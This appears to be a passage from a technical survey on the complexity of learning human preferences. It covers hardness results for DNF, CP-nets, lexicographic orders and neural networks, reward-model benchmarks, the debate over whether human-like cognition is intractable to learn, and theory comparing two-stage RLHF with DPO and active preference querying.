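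Pitt and Valiant prove that, for any k of at least 4, rules with k lists remain hard to learn even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 lists. It is also hard to find a single list that accepts half of the acceptable behaviours and almost none of the unacceptable ones. In the same construction, no line may connect two checks that such a list omits, so finding the list would mean finding a large set of unconnected points, which is NP-hard.

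### The price of the easier form

The improper learner relies on the rule being equivalent to a set of conditions that must all hold. A behaviour fails all three lists exactly when it fails at least one check in each. So the rule holds if, for every way of picking one check from each list, at least one of the picked checks passes. The lists in the table give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 conditions, such as "check 2, check 1 or check 4 passes", and some of them are redundant.

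To learn the conditions, the algorithm starts with every possible "or" of at most three features or their negations, then deletes each one that some acceptable behaviour violates. The remaining conditions form the hypothesis. Acceptable behaviours satisfy all the true conditions, so the algorithm keeps them all. The learned rule can be too strict, but it never accepts a behaviour that the reviewer would reject, which is useful in a safety rule. This guarantee requires correct labels, because one unacceptable behaviour labelled acceptable can make the algorithm delete a true condition.

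The larger class needs more data. With 20 features, there are 3⁶⁰ possible three-list rules, because each list can require, forbid or ignore each feature. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound for these rules is about 1,400 examples. The larger class has 9,920 possible conditions, and a hypothesis may include any subset of them, which raises the bound to about 138,000 examples. Both figures are upper bounds, so the easier form may require fewer extra examples than the difference between them. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the first bound and multiplies the second by eight.

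In return, the computation takes only a few seconds, because testing 9,920 conditions on 138,000 examples takes at most 1.4 billion steps. Trying all the three-list rules at a billion rules a second could take more than a trillion years.

The learned rule is also harder to read. Three lists of five checks each become up to 125 conditions, plus any false conditions that the data did not rule out. No fast method can always convert these conditions back into three lists of similar accuracy, because such a method, combined with the fast learner for the conditions, would give a fast learner for the original form.

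Pitt and Valiant note that their proofs show hardness only for particular distributions. In the distribution used in this proof, every behaviour fails one or two checks, in a pattern that encodes a hard graph.

### Preferences that depend on context

Preferences can depend on context in ways that a linear reward on the obvious features can't express. Suppose a user prefers answers that contain code, and wants a short explanation when there is code and a long one when there isn't. A linear reward with one weight for code and one for brevity can't represent this, because brevity changes the score by the same amount whether or not the answer contains code. Adding a third feature, which equals 1 for short answers with code and 0 otherwise, solves the problem. With weights of 3, −1 and 2 on code, brevity and the new feature, short answers with code score 4, long answers with code score 3, long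 answers without code score 0, and short answers without code score −1, which matches her preferences.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents such preferences directly. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues developed these networks in *CP-nets* for preferences that hold when everything else is equal ("ceteris paribus"). Each attribute has a table that gives its preferred value, which may depend on the values of other attributes, called its parents. In the example, code is the parent of explanation length. A network ranks one response above another if a chain of single-attribute improvements leads from the worse to the better. It leaves some pairs unranked and gives no scores.

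The amount of data needed to learn a conditional preference network depends on how many other attributes, called parents, can affect the preference over each attribute. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) studies networks whose dependencies never form a loop, learned from comparisons between objects that differ in one attribute. With n yes-or-no attributes and no limit on parents, the VC dimension is 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than a million for n = 20. With at most k parents per attribute, it is at least (n − k)2ᵏ + 2ᵏ − 1, which is 75 for n = 20 and k = 2, and earlier work showed that it grows at about this rate. A few thousand comparisons can therefore be enough when each attribute depends on only a few others.

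Computation can still be an obstacle. Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved in *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* that learning a network from pairwise comparisons is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the hardness holds for networks with at most two parents per attribute and for pairs that differ in at most two attributes. If every pair differs in exactly one attribute, learning takes polynomial time, because each comparison gives one entry in one table. A comparison of responses that differ in two attributes may follow from several chains of improvements, and the comparison doesn't determine which. Two answers sampled from a chatbot usually differ in many attributes.

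The difficulty of fitting also depends on what counts as a fit. In a network with no dependencies, each attribute has one preferred value regardless of context. Under a strict standard, the network must rank the chosen response above the rejected one. The chosen response must then have the preferred value on every attribute where the two differ, so the learner can read these values directly from the data. Under a lenient standard, the network must only avoid ranking the rejected response higher, so the chosen response needs the preferred value on at least one of those attributes. Each comparison then becomes an "or" condition on the unknown preferred values. Satisfying all these conditions together is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Learning Separable Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (Lang and Mengin, 2009) analyses three such standards and proves that fitting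 under the lenient one is NP-hard.

The lenient standard suits real comparisons better. A person who picks a well-sourced but rambling answer over a concise one without sources hasn't shown that she prefers rambling answers.

### Lexicographic orders

A lexicographic order ranks the attributes by importance and compares two responses on the most important attribute where they differ. A developer might want correctness to come first, then sourcing, then brevity. If these attributes are yes-or-no, a linear reward with weights of 4, 2 and 1 gives the same order. With 20 attributes, the largest weight would be 524,288 times the smallest, so the cap on w that developers use in maximum-likelihood fitting can exclude this reward.

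A greedy algorithm finds a lexicographic order that fits every comparison, if one exists. Suppose a person makes three comparisons.

| Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|
| correct, unsourced, long | incorrect, sourced, short |
| correct, sourced, long | correct, unsourced, short |
| incorrect, sourced, short | incorrect, sourced, long |

The algorithm looks for an attribute on which the same value is preferred in every comparison where the answers differ. Sourcing fails because the preferred answer is unsourced in the first comparison and sourced in the second. Brevity fails because the preferred answer is long in the first two comparisons and short in the third. Correctness passes, so the algorithm ranks it first, which settles the first comparison. Only the second of the remaining comparisons differs on sourcing, so sourcing goes next and settles it, and brevity settles the third. The algorithm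 never has to undo a choice, because if an ordering fits the comparisons, it still fits after a passing attribute is moved to the top.

*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) extends this to trees, in which both the importance of an attribute and its preferred value may depend on the values of more important attributes. In the paper's example, a buyer prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops she cares most about colour, and among desktops about the DVD drive. She also prefers yellow for laptops but black for desktops. The table gives the computational complexity of finding a tree that fits every comparison.

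| | Preferred values known | Unknown but the same everywhere | Dependent on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order of importance | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Order depends on context | Polynomial | NP-complete | Polynomial |

The hard case allows more freedom than the case to its left and less than the case to its right. Booth and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a buyer who prefers a yellow laptop with a DVD writer to a black one with a plain reader. The learner can attribute this to the colour or the drive. If it chooses the colour, yellow has to be the preferred colour for desktops too. But the buyer chose a black desktop over a yellow one twice, once when the black one had the better drive and once when it had the worse, so neither attribute can come first for desktops. If preferred values may depend on context, the learner's choice for laptops doesn't affect desktops,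 and the greedy algorithm works again.

As with the three lists, a learner can avoid the hard problem by fitting the larger class, but this requires more data. The VC dimension is n when there is a single order of importance and preferred values don't depend on context, but it rises to 2ⁿ − 1 when preferred values do depend on context. Booth and colleagues consider this discouraging but not fatal, since decision trees have a VC dimension of the same order and work well in practice.

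Booth and colleagues show that when a few answers are mistaken, finding the tree that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-complete for all six versions. The result for a single order with known preferred values comes from *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006), which also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a constant factor of the fewest mistakes unless P = NP. The greedy algorithm can exceed that minimum by a factor proportional to the number of attributes.

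Schmitt and Martignon study take-the-best, a rule that psychologists use to model quick human judgments. To guess which of two German cities is larger, the rule checks cues one at a time, such as whether the city has a major football team, and stops at the first cue that distinguishes them. It ranks cues by how often each one is right over all pairs. Schmitt and Martignon show that this ranking can miss an order that fits every comparison, whereas a greedy algorithm that re-evaluates cues on the pairs still undecided finds such an order whenever one exists.

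An exact solution is practical for a moderate number of attributes, even though the problem is computationally hard. The mistakes an attribute causes depend on which attributes come before it, but not on their order, so an algorithm can search subsets of attributes instead of all the orders. For 20 attributes, there are about a million subsets, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. *Randomized Algorithms* describes an exponential-time dynamic program of this kind that marketing researchers have used on small problems.

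### Neural networks

A neural reward model passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights of all of them. In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights reproduce a given set of labels is NP-complete even for a network of three units. Each of the two hidden units outputs 1 if the input lies on one side of its hyperplane, and the output unit outputs 1 if both hidden units do. Pitt and Valiant mention a related result by Nimrod Megiddo that efficient learning of a union of two halfspaces would imply RP = NP. Linear programming can fit a single halfspace when the labels contain no errors, so adding a second halfspace is what makes the problem hard.

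Blum and Rivest's theorem assumes a fixed, tiny network, units whose output jumps from "no" to "yes", and data that an adversary may choose. Developers avoid the first restriction by training networks with far more units than the task seems to need, which is similar to replacing three lists with thousands of conditions.

For some functions, a larger network doesn't make learning easier. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) studies networks of rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the Learning with Rounding problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm learns every such network with two hidden layers and polynomially bounded weights to a small enough error. This holds even when the inputs are Gaussian, the labels contain no errors, and the learner may return any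 hypothesis.

Learning with Rounding is a variant of Learning with Errors, the lattice problem used to show that learning with Massart noise is hard. It rounds the inner product x·s of an input x and a secret vector s to a coarser scale, instead of adding a random error. Rounding hides s without randomness, so the labels are noise-free and a network can compute them exactly.

Chen and colleagues also prove, without any cryptographic assumption, a bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data and not individual examples. Gradient descent on large batches nearly fits this description.

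*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) shows that even networks with a single hidden layer are hard to learn if the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise and a continuous version of Learning with Errors is hard. The proof first shows that a single unit with a periodic response is hard to learn, and then builds that response from ordinary units. Well-behaved inputs therefore don't make neural networks tractable to learn in general, although they do make halfspaces with Massart noise tractable.

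### What reward models achieve in practice

Developers routinely train useful reward models by gradient descent. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern every network of a given shape, including those that compute cryptographic functions. Human judgments of chatbot answers may be much simpler.

This is partly because reward models start from a pretrained language model. If the developer trains only a linear layer on the model's fixed features, the problem is again convex and takes minutes to solve. If the solution still mispredicts many of the training comparisons, the cause is the features, the labels or the loss, so a longer search won't help.

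The features must be able to express the judgment. In the code example, suppose the pairs differ only in length and half of them contain code. A reward whose only features are code and brevity then does no better than chance, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. A language model with thousands of features may well have one that captures the combination, but no theorem guarantees it. Fitting the linear layer takes little computation only because pretraining has already produced the features, and pretraining is itself a non-convex fit to a huge amount of text. Many developers also update the whole network on the comparisons, in which case the convex guarantee no longer applies.

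Benchmarks give some idea of how well a fitted reward model works. RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues published in 2025, tests mainly whether a reward model scores the best of four responses highest. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, which used pairs. Part of the drop comes from the format, since a model that gets 95% of pairs right, with independent errors, would pick the best of four only 86% of the time. The strongest models released in 2025 scored in the mid-80s on RewardBench 2.

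These figures depend heavily on which responses the benchmark contains. RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied the style of responses separately from their content. Leading reward models looked accurate when the better response had the more elaborate style, but they averaged 46.6%, worse than guessing, when the worse response had it. Later models do much better on these harder pairs.

If people err on about 20% of their answers, as the retest figures suggested, a perfect model of their stable preferences would match only about 80% of those answers. Scores well above 80% come from pairs whose correct answer the benchmark's developers could establish more reliably.

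*A Theory of Universal Learning* describes a long-standing criticism of PAC learning, that real data are rarely worst-case and practical learning is often much faster than distribution-free theory predicts. It instead fixes the distribution and studies how quickly the error falls as the number of examples grows. This makes the sample bounds less pessimistic but does not address running time. No one yet has a theory of why gradient descent finds good reward models, which would also have to identify the properties of human judgments that make them easy to compute with.

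### The claim that human-like behaviour is intractable to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, draw a much stronger conclusion from worst-case hardness. They claim a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, and conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys".

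They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can sample from a distribution D of situations paired with human behaviours. She has to find a program of at most a given length that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of appropriate ones in situation s, the program A must satisfy

P(A(s) is in B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the size of the situation and ε(n) may shrink like one over a polynomial. A comparison has two possible answers. If only one is appropriate, the task is to predict people's choices a little more than half the time.

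The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, is promised that one of two cases holds, and must decide which. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Dr. Ingenia had a method that always worked, we could run it on these samples and test its output on fresh ones. If the output beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem.

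Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently in the proof. A method that learns from human behaviour may fail on Hirahara's samples, in which case it does not solve an intractable problem. The proof shows that no method can learn from every efficiently samplable distribution, which theorists already knew.

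Guerzhoy supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof doesn't depend on the behaviour being human, so it would also show that nobody can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, or to tell dark images from bright ones. But neural networks classify ImageNet photographs well, and telling dark images from bright ones only requires averaging the pixels. The same reasoning would make it intractable to predict human comparisons with 51% accuracy.

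Van Rooij and colleagues argue that their theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia's conditions are idealised in her favour. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some respects but harder in another, by requiring a method that works for arbitrary distributions. According to the Dutch linguistics site Neerlandistiek (2024), van Rooij qualified the theorem in a lecture by saying that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A developer who picks an architecture suited to language makes such an assumption.

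One way to repair the proof might be to find hard cases within human behaviour. People can carry out encryption algorithms, for example, and nobody could learn to predict their ciphertexts without the key. Guerzhoy answers that this hardly counts against learning to behave like a person, because leaving the key out of the data makes the problem artificial. People also do complicated calculations on paper, but data that included the intermediate steps could be much easier to learn from. He thinks a successful proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and deal with learners whose built-in assumptions happen to suit that behaviour.

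Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof, but it doesn't show that human judgments are easy to learn, and he doesn't claim it does. People make these judgments quickly, but that doesn't show they are easy to learn either. The networks of Chen and colleagues also compute their outputs quickly, yet no efficient algorithm can learn all of them from examples if Learning with Rounding is hard.

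## Learning a reward or learning the policy directly

After fitting a reward model, a developer usually trains a policy with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and fits the policy's probabilities to the human comparisons. Both methods use the same human answers, so they differ mainly in whether they represent the preferences as a reward model or as a policy.

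### The link between reward and policy

Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually includes the KL penalty for leaving the starting model. For a single prompt, let μ(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and let β be the weight of the penalty. The policy π should maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/μ(y)).

To find the best policy, define π\*(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

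r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/μ(y)) + β ln Z.

Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. For example, if three responses have starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then with β = 1 the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

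The formula is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10²⁴⁹ responses of 53 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z cancels from that difference:

r(a) − r(b) = β ln(π\*(a)/μ(a)) − β ln(π\*(b)/μ(b)).

DPO substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula, replaces π\* with the trainable policy π, and maximises the likelihood of the recorded answers. Each comparison requires only the probabilities of two recorded responses under two models. Every policy has an implied reward, β ln(π(y)/μ(y)), so DPO in effect fits a reward model written as a policy.

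### When the two routes agree

Suppose the reward class consists of exactly the implied rewards of the policies in the policy class, up to a constant for each prompt. Both routes then maximise the same likelihood over the same functions, so they find the same reward. DPO outputs the policy with that implied reward. The two-stage route looks for the policy that maximises that reward minus the penalty, which by the identity is the same policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves versions of this result for exact optimisation. The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they are misleading.

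A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to, so using it to score new responses adds no information about those preferences. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which the two-stage route does better than learning the policy directly, and developers of the most capable models at the time almost always used it. In practice, then, either the reward and policy classes must differ, there must be too little data for both fits to be equally good, or the optimisation must be inexact.

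### When a class is too small

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares learning a reward first with learning the policy directly. It assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation, so any difference in results comes from the reward and policy classes. A small example reproduces the paper's main cases. A prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 3, 0 and 3. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, people compare all pairs equally often, and β = 0.5. A rich reward class can give each answer any score, and a rich policy class can give it any probability. In the poor classes, the score is a multiple of length, and the probability is proportional to exp(θ × length), with lengths of 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the resulting policy's expected reward minus the penalty.

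| Reward class | Policy class | Two-stage route | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Rich | Poor | 2.45 | 2.00 |
| Poor | Rich | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| Poor | Poor | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People prefer both the short answer and the long answer to the medium one. For a hypothesis that can only weight length, these preferences cancel, and the best-fitting weight is zero. DPO with the poor policy class therefore leaves the starting model unchanged, and it still gives the medium answer a third of the time. The two-stage route with a rich reward class learns the three rewards correctly, and its second stage then reduces the medium answer's probability to less than 1% by favouring either long or short answers. With a poor reward class, all three answers get the same score, so the second stage cannot improve on the starting model.

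Shi and colleagues prove that the first three patterns hold in general. DPO never beats the two-stage route when the reward class is rich, and never loses to it when the policy class is rich. When both classes are too small and one contains the other, either route can win. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes can help DPO when both classes are too small in the same way, but it does not always close the gap when only the policy class is too small.

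They also tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model. With half of the policy's layers frozen, the two-stage route beat a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. When the whole policy could be trained but only the last layers of the reward model could change, the two-stage route did worse than DPO. The first test favoured the two-stage route because its reward model was the same model that supplied the "human" preferences, whereas a developer with real annotators never has a perfect reward model to start from.

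### Counting reward features and policy features

With limited data, the sizes of the classes also affect how many comparisons each route needs. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, study a linear reward with d_R features and a policy whose probabilities are proportional to exp(θ·ψ(y)), where ψ(y) contains d_P features of the response. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that both classes contain the functions they need, and that an oracle solves every optimisation problem exactly. Apart from constants, logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features, the estimation error with n comparisons costs

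- √(d_R/n) in true reward for the two-stage route;
- d_P/(βn) in true reward for DPO.

Both routes also lose some reward because the penalty keeps them near the starting model. This loss is at most β times the KL divergence between the best unpenalised policy and the starting model. The two-stage route can reduce β to zero without raising its bound, but a small β makes DPO's estimation error large. Nika and colleagues set β = √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of √(d_P/n). If the policy has 5,000 features and the reward 50, DPO needs 100 times as many comparisons as the two-stage route for the same accuracy.

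With a fixed β, DPO's bound falls faster than the two-stage bound as n grows. For the same numbers of features and β = 0.1, it becomes the lower of the two at about 50 million comparisons. This advantage may come from the analysis rather than the method, since the work on greedy sampling discussed earlier proves that the two-stage route's error also falls in proportion to 1/n under a KL penalty.

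If no linear reward comes closer than ε to the true one, the two-stage bound rises by 2ε, and more data can't remove that increase. DPO's bound can still go to zero if the policy class contains the best policy and β shrinks as n grows, which agrees with the third row of the table.

These bounds don't explain why a policy would need more features than a reward. Shi and colleagues point out that, for policies of this form, the same weights can describe both the reward and its best policy, in which case the two routes need the same number of comparisons. But a language model chooses one token at a time rather than scoring whole responses.

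### Why token-by-token policies are harder to fit

A policy that writes token by token has to choose early tokens according to what is likely to follow. Suppose responses have two tokens, the reward is 2 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. The starting model produces a good second token 90% of the time after first token A and 10% of the time after first token B. Although the reward depends only on the second token, the best policy also changes the probabilities of the first. Before normalisation, it multiplies the probability of A by 0.9e² + 0.1 = 6.75 and that of B by 0.1e² + 0.9 = 1.64, which shifts the odds towards A by a factor of 4.1.

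The policy may need a different factor for each of 50,000 possible first tokens, because the factor depends on how the starting model tends to continue from that token. The logarithms of these factors, multiplied by β, are the values of a soft value function, a term from reinforcement learning. DPO has to fit this value function together with the reward, whereas a reward model has to fit only the reward.

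Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses. The true reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, and the learner already knows the weights for the second token. Fitting a reward model can exploit this sparsity, but the value function generally makes the policy's weights dense. The table lists the error bounds, ignoring constants and the allowed failure probability.

| Method | Squared error on compared pairs | d = 1,000, k = 10, n = 1,000,000 |
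|---|---|---|
| Reward fit with at most k nonzero weights | k·ln(d)/n | 0.00007 |
| Reward fit with a penalty on absolute weights | √(k·ln(d)/n) | 0.008 |
| DPO, lower bound for any estimator | d/n | 0.001 |

The first method has a much lower error than DPO, but the obvious way to compute it is to try all 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten features. The second method is computationally efficient, but the error it guarantees is above DPO's lower bound in this example. The same is true wherever the lower bound applies, because it requires n to be at least of order d², and d/n is then smaller than √(k·ln(d)/n). The theorem therefore proves that the two-stage route can save comparisons, but not that an efficient algorithm can achieve the saving. An efficient algorithm may well do so, since the penalised fit's error falls to k·ln(d)/n when the data vary enough, as in the earlier work on sparsity, but Shi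 and colleagues don't prove this for their task.

### When judging is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues offer a broader explanation for the two-stage route's success. People can often recognise a good output more easily than they can produce one. To judge a path through a maze, a person only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every point. The explanation makes two assumptions:

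- the reward behind people's judgments is simpler than the best policy for it;
- training finds simple reward functions from fewer comparisons.

If both are true, the first stage finds a simple reward and the second stage searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies. Swamy and colleagues call the two-stage route proper learning because it stays within this smaller class of policies.

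They tested the idea on Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 93,000 human comparisons to summarise forum posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and used the same comparisons. In the second stage, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst, so both routes used the same optimiser. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the direct route's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error of a win rate on 600 test posts is about 2 points.

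A second pass of ordinary DPO over the comparisons didn't close the gap, so the two-stage route's extra training steps can't be the whole cause. Swamy and colleagues also considered whether the generated summaries, which contain no new human information, help by making the optimisation easier. Nearly tripling the number of generated comparisons by adding posts barely changed the result.

They then chose two tasks on which judging an output should be no simpler than producing one. The first was writing two-word summaries, which takes almost no planning, and the two-stage route gained only about 1 point. The second used ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A reward model can predict this score only if it has learned the reference, and a policy that has learned the reference can copy it. The two-stage route brought no gain on this task. The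 policy hadn't reached a ceiling, because more training with ordinary DPO still raised the ROUGE-L score slightly.

These results fit the explanation, but the two tasks changed more than the difficulty of judging. GPT-4o both wrote and ranked the two-word summaries used for training, so that training used no human comparisons. If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear with enough data, but it stayed roughly constant as the number of comparisons grew. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 comparisons are probably far too few to determine the best policy. That may be right, but we would also expect a constant gap if the cause had nothing to do with the amount of data.

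### Are simple rewards easier to find?

The second assumption doesn't follow from standard learning theory. If the reward class and the policy class contain the same functions, the finite-class bound gives the same number of comparisons for both. Any reduction in comparisons must come from a tendency of gradient descent to find simple functions first. Swamy and colleagues list several proposed reasons for such a tendency, but none of them is a theorem about reward models.

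No efficient algorithm is known for learning some simple functions, such as parity rules with noisy labels or the cryptographic networks of Chen and colleagues. So whether training finds simple rewards easily depends on which simple functions human judgments resemble.

Swamy and colleagues trained the same network on the same comparisons of summaries, once as a reward model that scores whole summaries and once as a policy. The reward model predicted held-out comparisons better. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. This suggests that a small network can judge summaries, though it doesn't show that writing them requires a large one.

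### Saved comparisons and saved computation

Even with a perfect reward model, the two-stage method still requires finding a good policy. Swamy and colleagues note that this means solving a hard reinforcement learning problem, whereas computing the reward implied by a policy takes only a logarithm.

Suppose each prompt is a logical formula, and a response assigns "true" or "false" to each of the formula's variables. The reward is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. A developer can program this reward without collecting any comparisons. But unless RP = NP, no efficient method can turn it into an efficient policy that usually finds a satisfying assignment whenever one exists, because that would solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time. DPO doesn't avoid this difficulty, because although its loss takes little compute, its policy class probably contains no policy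 that solves every formula quickly.

The second stage can be difficult even in the example with three answers. When the policy depends only on length, its value has two peaks, one where the policy favours long answers and one where it favours short ones. The starting model lies in the valley between them, where the gradient is exactly zero, so gradient ascent never changes it.

Nika and colleagues prove that, under a version of policy-gradient training, the second stage's optimisation error shrinks in proportion to exp(−t) after t steps, so seven more steps cut it by a factor of about 1,000. But each step uses the features of every possible response to every prompt in the data, which no computer could do for 53-token responses. The theorem also assumes that these feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many policy features as there are prompt-response pairs.

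Developers therefore sample responses instead of listing them all. In the summarisation experiments, taking 25 samples per post meant generating up to 2.3 million summaries, which ordinary DPO would not have required. Sampling works well when the current policy produces good responses fairly often. If only one response in a million is good, 25 samples have a 0.0025% chance of including one, however accurate the reward model is.

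## Choosing which responses to compare

A developer who keeps collecting comparisons while the policy trains can choose which responses people compare. In Zhu and colleagues' four-action example, people compared a₂ and a₃ only once. A learner that chose its own comparisons would collect a few between a₁ and a₂, then use the rest on a₂ and a₃.

To do this, the learner needs a measure of its uncertainty. For a linear reward, the usual measure for a new pair with difference vector z is √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is the sum of the matrices zzᵀ from all past comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity to make V invertible. After 99 comparisons with z = (0, 1) and one with z = (1, 0), the uncertainty is about 0.1 for a new pair with z = (0, 1) and about 1 for a new pair with z = (1, 0). Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its difference vector, and d features allow only d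 independent directions. A learner that compares only uncertain pairs therefore stops after a number of comparisons that depends on d and the required accuracy, regardless of how many responses exist.

A learner can easily find the most uncertain pair in a list of 1,000, but the search is much harder when a behaviour unfolds over many steps and the learner can only pick a policy and observe the result. In that setting, several methods look for two policies whose average features differ as much as possible in the directions the learner is uncertain about. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this search is computationally intractable even for small systems whose states and actions fit in a table.

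An ordinary planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step because the total reward is a sum over steps. Uncertainty is the length of a sum of vectors, so whether an action increases it depends on what the policy does at every other step. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are about 10³⁰ policies to try. Wu and Sun (2023) note in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that many of these methods also keep track of every policy that might still be the best, a set that can be exponentially large.

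### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues put an interface between the human judge and an existing reinforcement learning algorithm that expects numerical rewards, so they don't need to design a new exploration method. The interface keeps a fixed reference behaviour, τ₀, and a set of reward functions consistent with the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a behaviour τ, the interface does the following.

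1. It checks whether all the reward functions in the set roughly agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they do, it returns this difference without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, it asks people to compare τ with τ₀ many times, and converts the share of answers in favour of τ into a reward difference with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. It returns this difference and removes the reward functions that no longer fit.

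The algorithm needs exactly as many interactions with its environment as it would with true rewards, if it tolerates small reward errors of size g. It asks on the order of d²/(α²g²) questions, up to logarithmic factors. The parameter d measures the complexity of the reward class, and is roughly the number of features for a linear reward. The parameter α is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward differences to choice probabilities. For Bradley-Terry answers, α equals the γ in Zhu and colleagues' error bound, so learning again requires more data when reward differences are large.

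The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of interactions, but it can still be larger. For a table of 1,000 state-action combinations and episodes of ten steps, the bounds are about 10⁶/ε² episodes and 10⁸/(α²ε²) questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the reward depends on only ten features, the bound on questions falls to 10⁴/(α²ε²), which for α = 0.2 is a quarter of the number of episodes. The interface therefore saves human effort when the reward is much simpler than the environment. Its analysis assumes that repeated answers to the same question are independent, as Ge and colleagues' method does.

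The slope α can't be zero. Wang and colleagues show that otherwise the best policy may be impossible to identify. Suppose one policy always produces a mediocre result, and another produces an excellent or a terrible one with equal probability. The choices of a judge who never errs reveal the order of the three results, but not whether the mediocre one is better than the average of the other two. As before, a noisy judge's choice frequencies would reveal this.

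The running time depends on the algorithm behind the interface. Wang and colleagues state that the combination is computationally efficient when they use UCBVI-BF, a planning method for small tables. They also combine the interface with GOLF, which handles far more general problems by searching for the most optimistic value function that fits the data. There they bound the numbers of interactions and questions but make no claim about computing time. The interface itself also takes computing time, because it has to check whether the remaining functions agree. For a linear reward this check is a convex problem, but no comparable method is known for neural reward models.

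### Exploring with random noise

Wu and Sun instead explore by adding noise to the learner's estimates. They assume both the rewards and the environment's transitions are linear in d known features. In each round, their algorithm takes these steps.

1. Fit the reward weights to all answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have left uncertain. Add similar noise to the estimated value of future states.
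3. Find the best policy for these noisy estimates by planning backwards from the last step.
4. Run this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
5. Draw random pairs of weight vectors from the noise distribution. Ask a person to compare the two behaviours only if the vectors disagree about their reward difference by more than a threshold, on average.

The noise sometimes makes a poorly understood behaviour look attractive, so the policy tries it, and people's answers then correct the estimate. Because the noise is added to the weights, the noisy reward is still a sum over steps and an ordinary planner can handle it. When answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are few enough actions to list, every step of the algorithm takes polynomial time.

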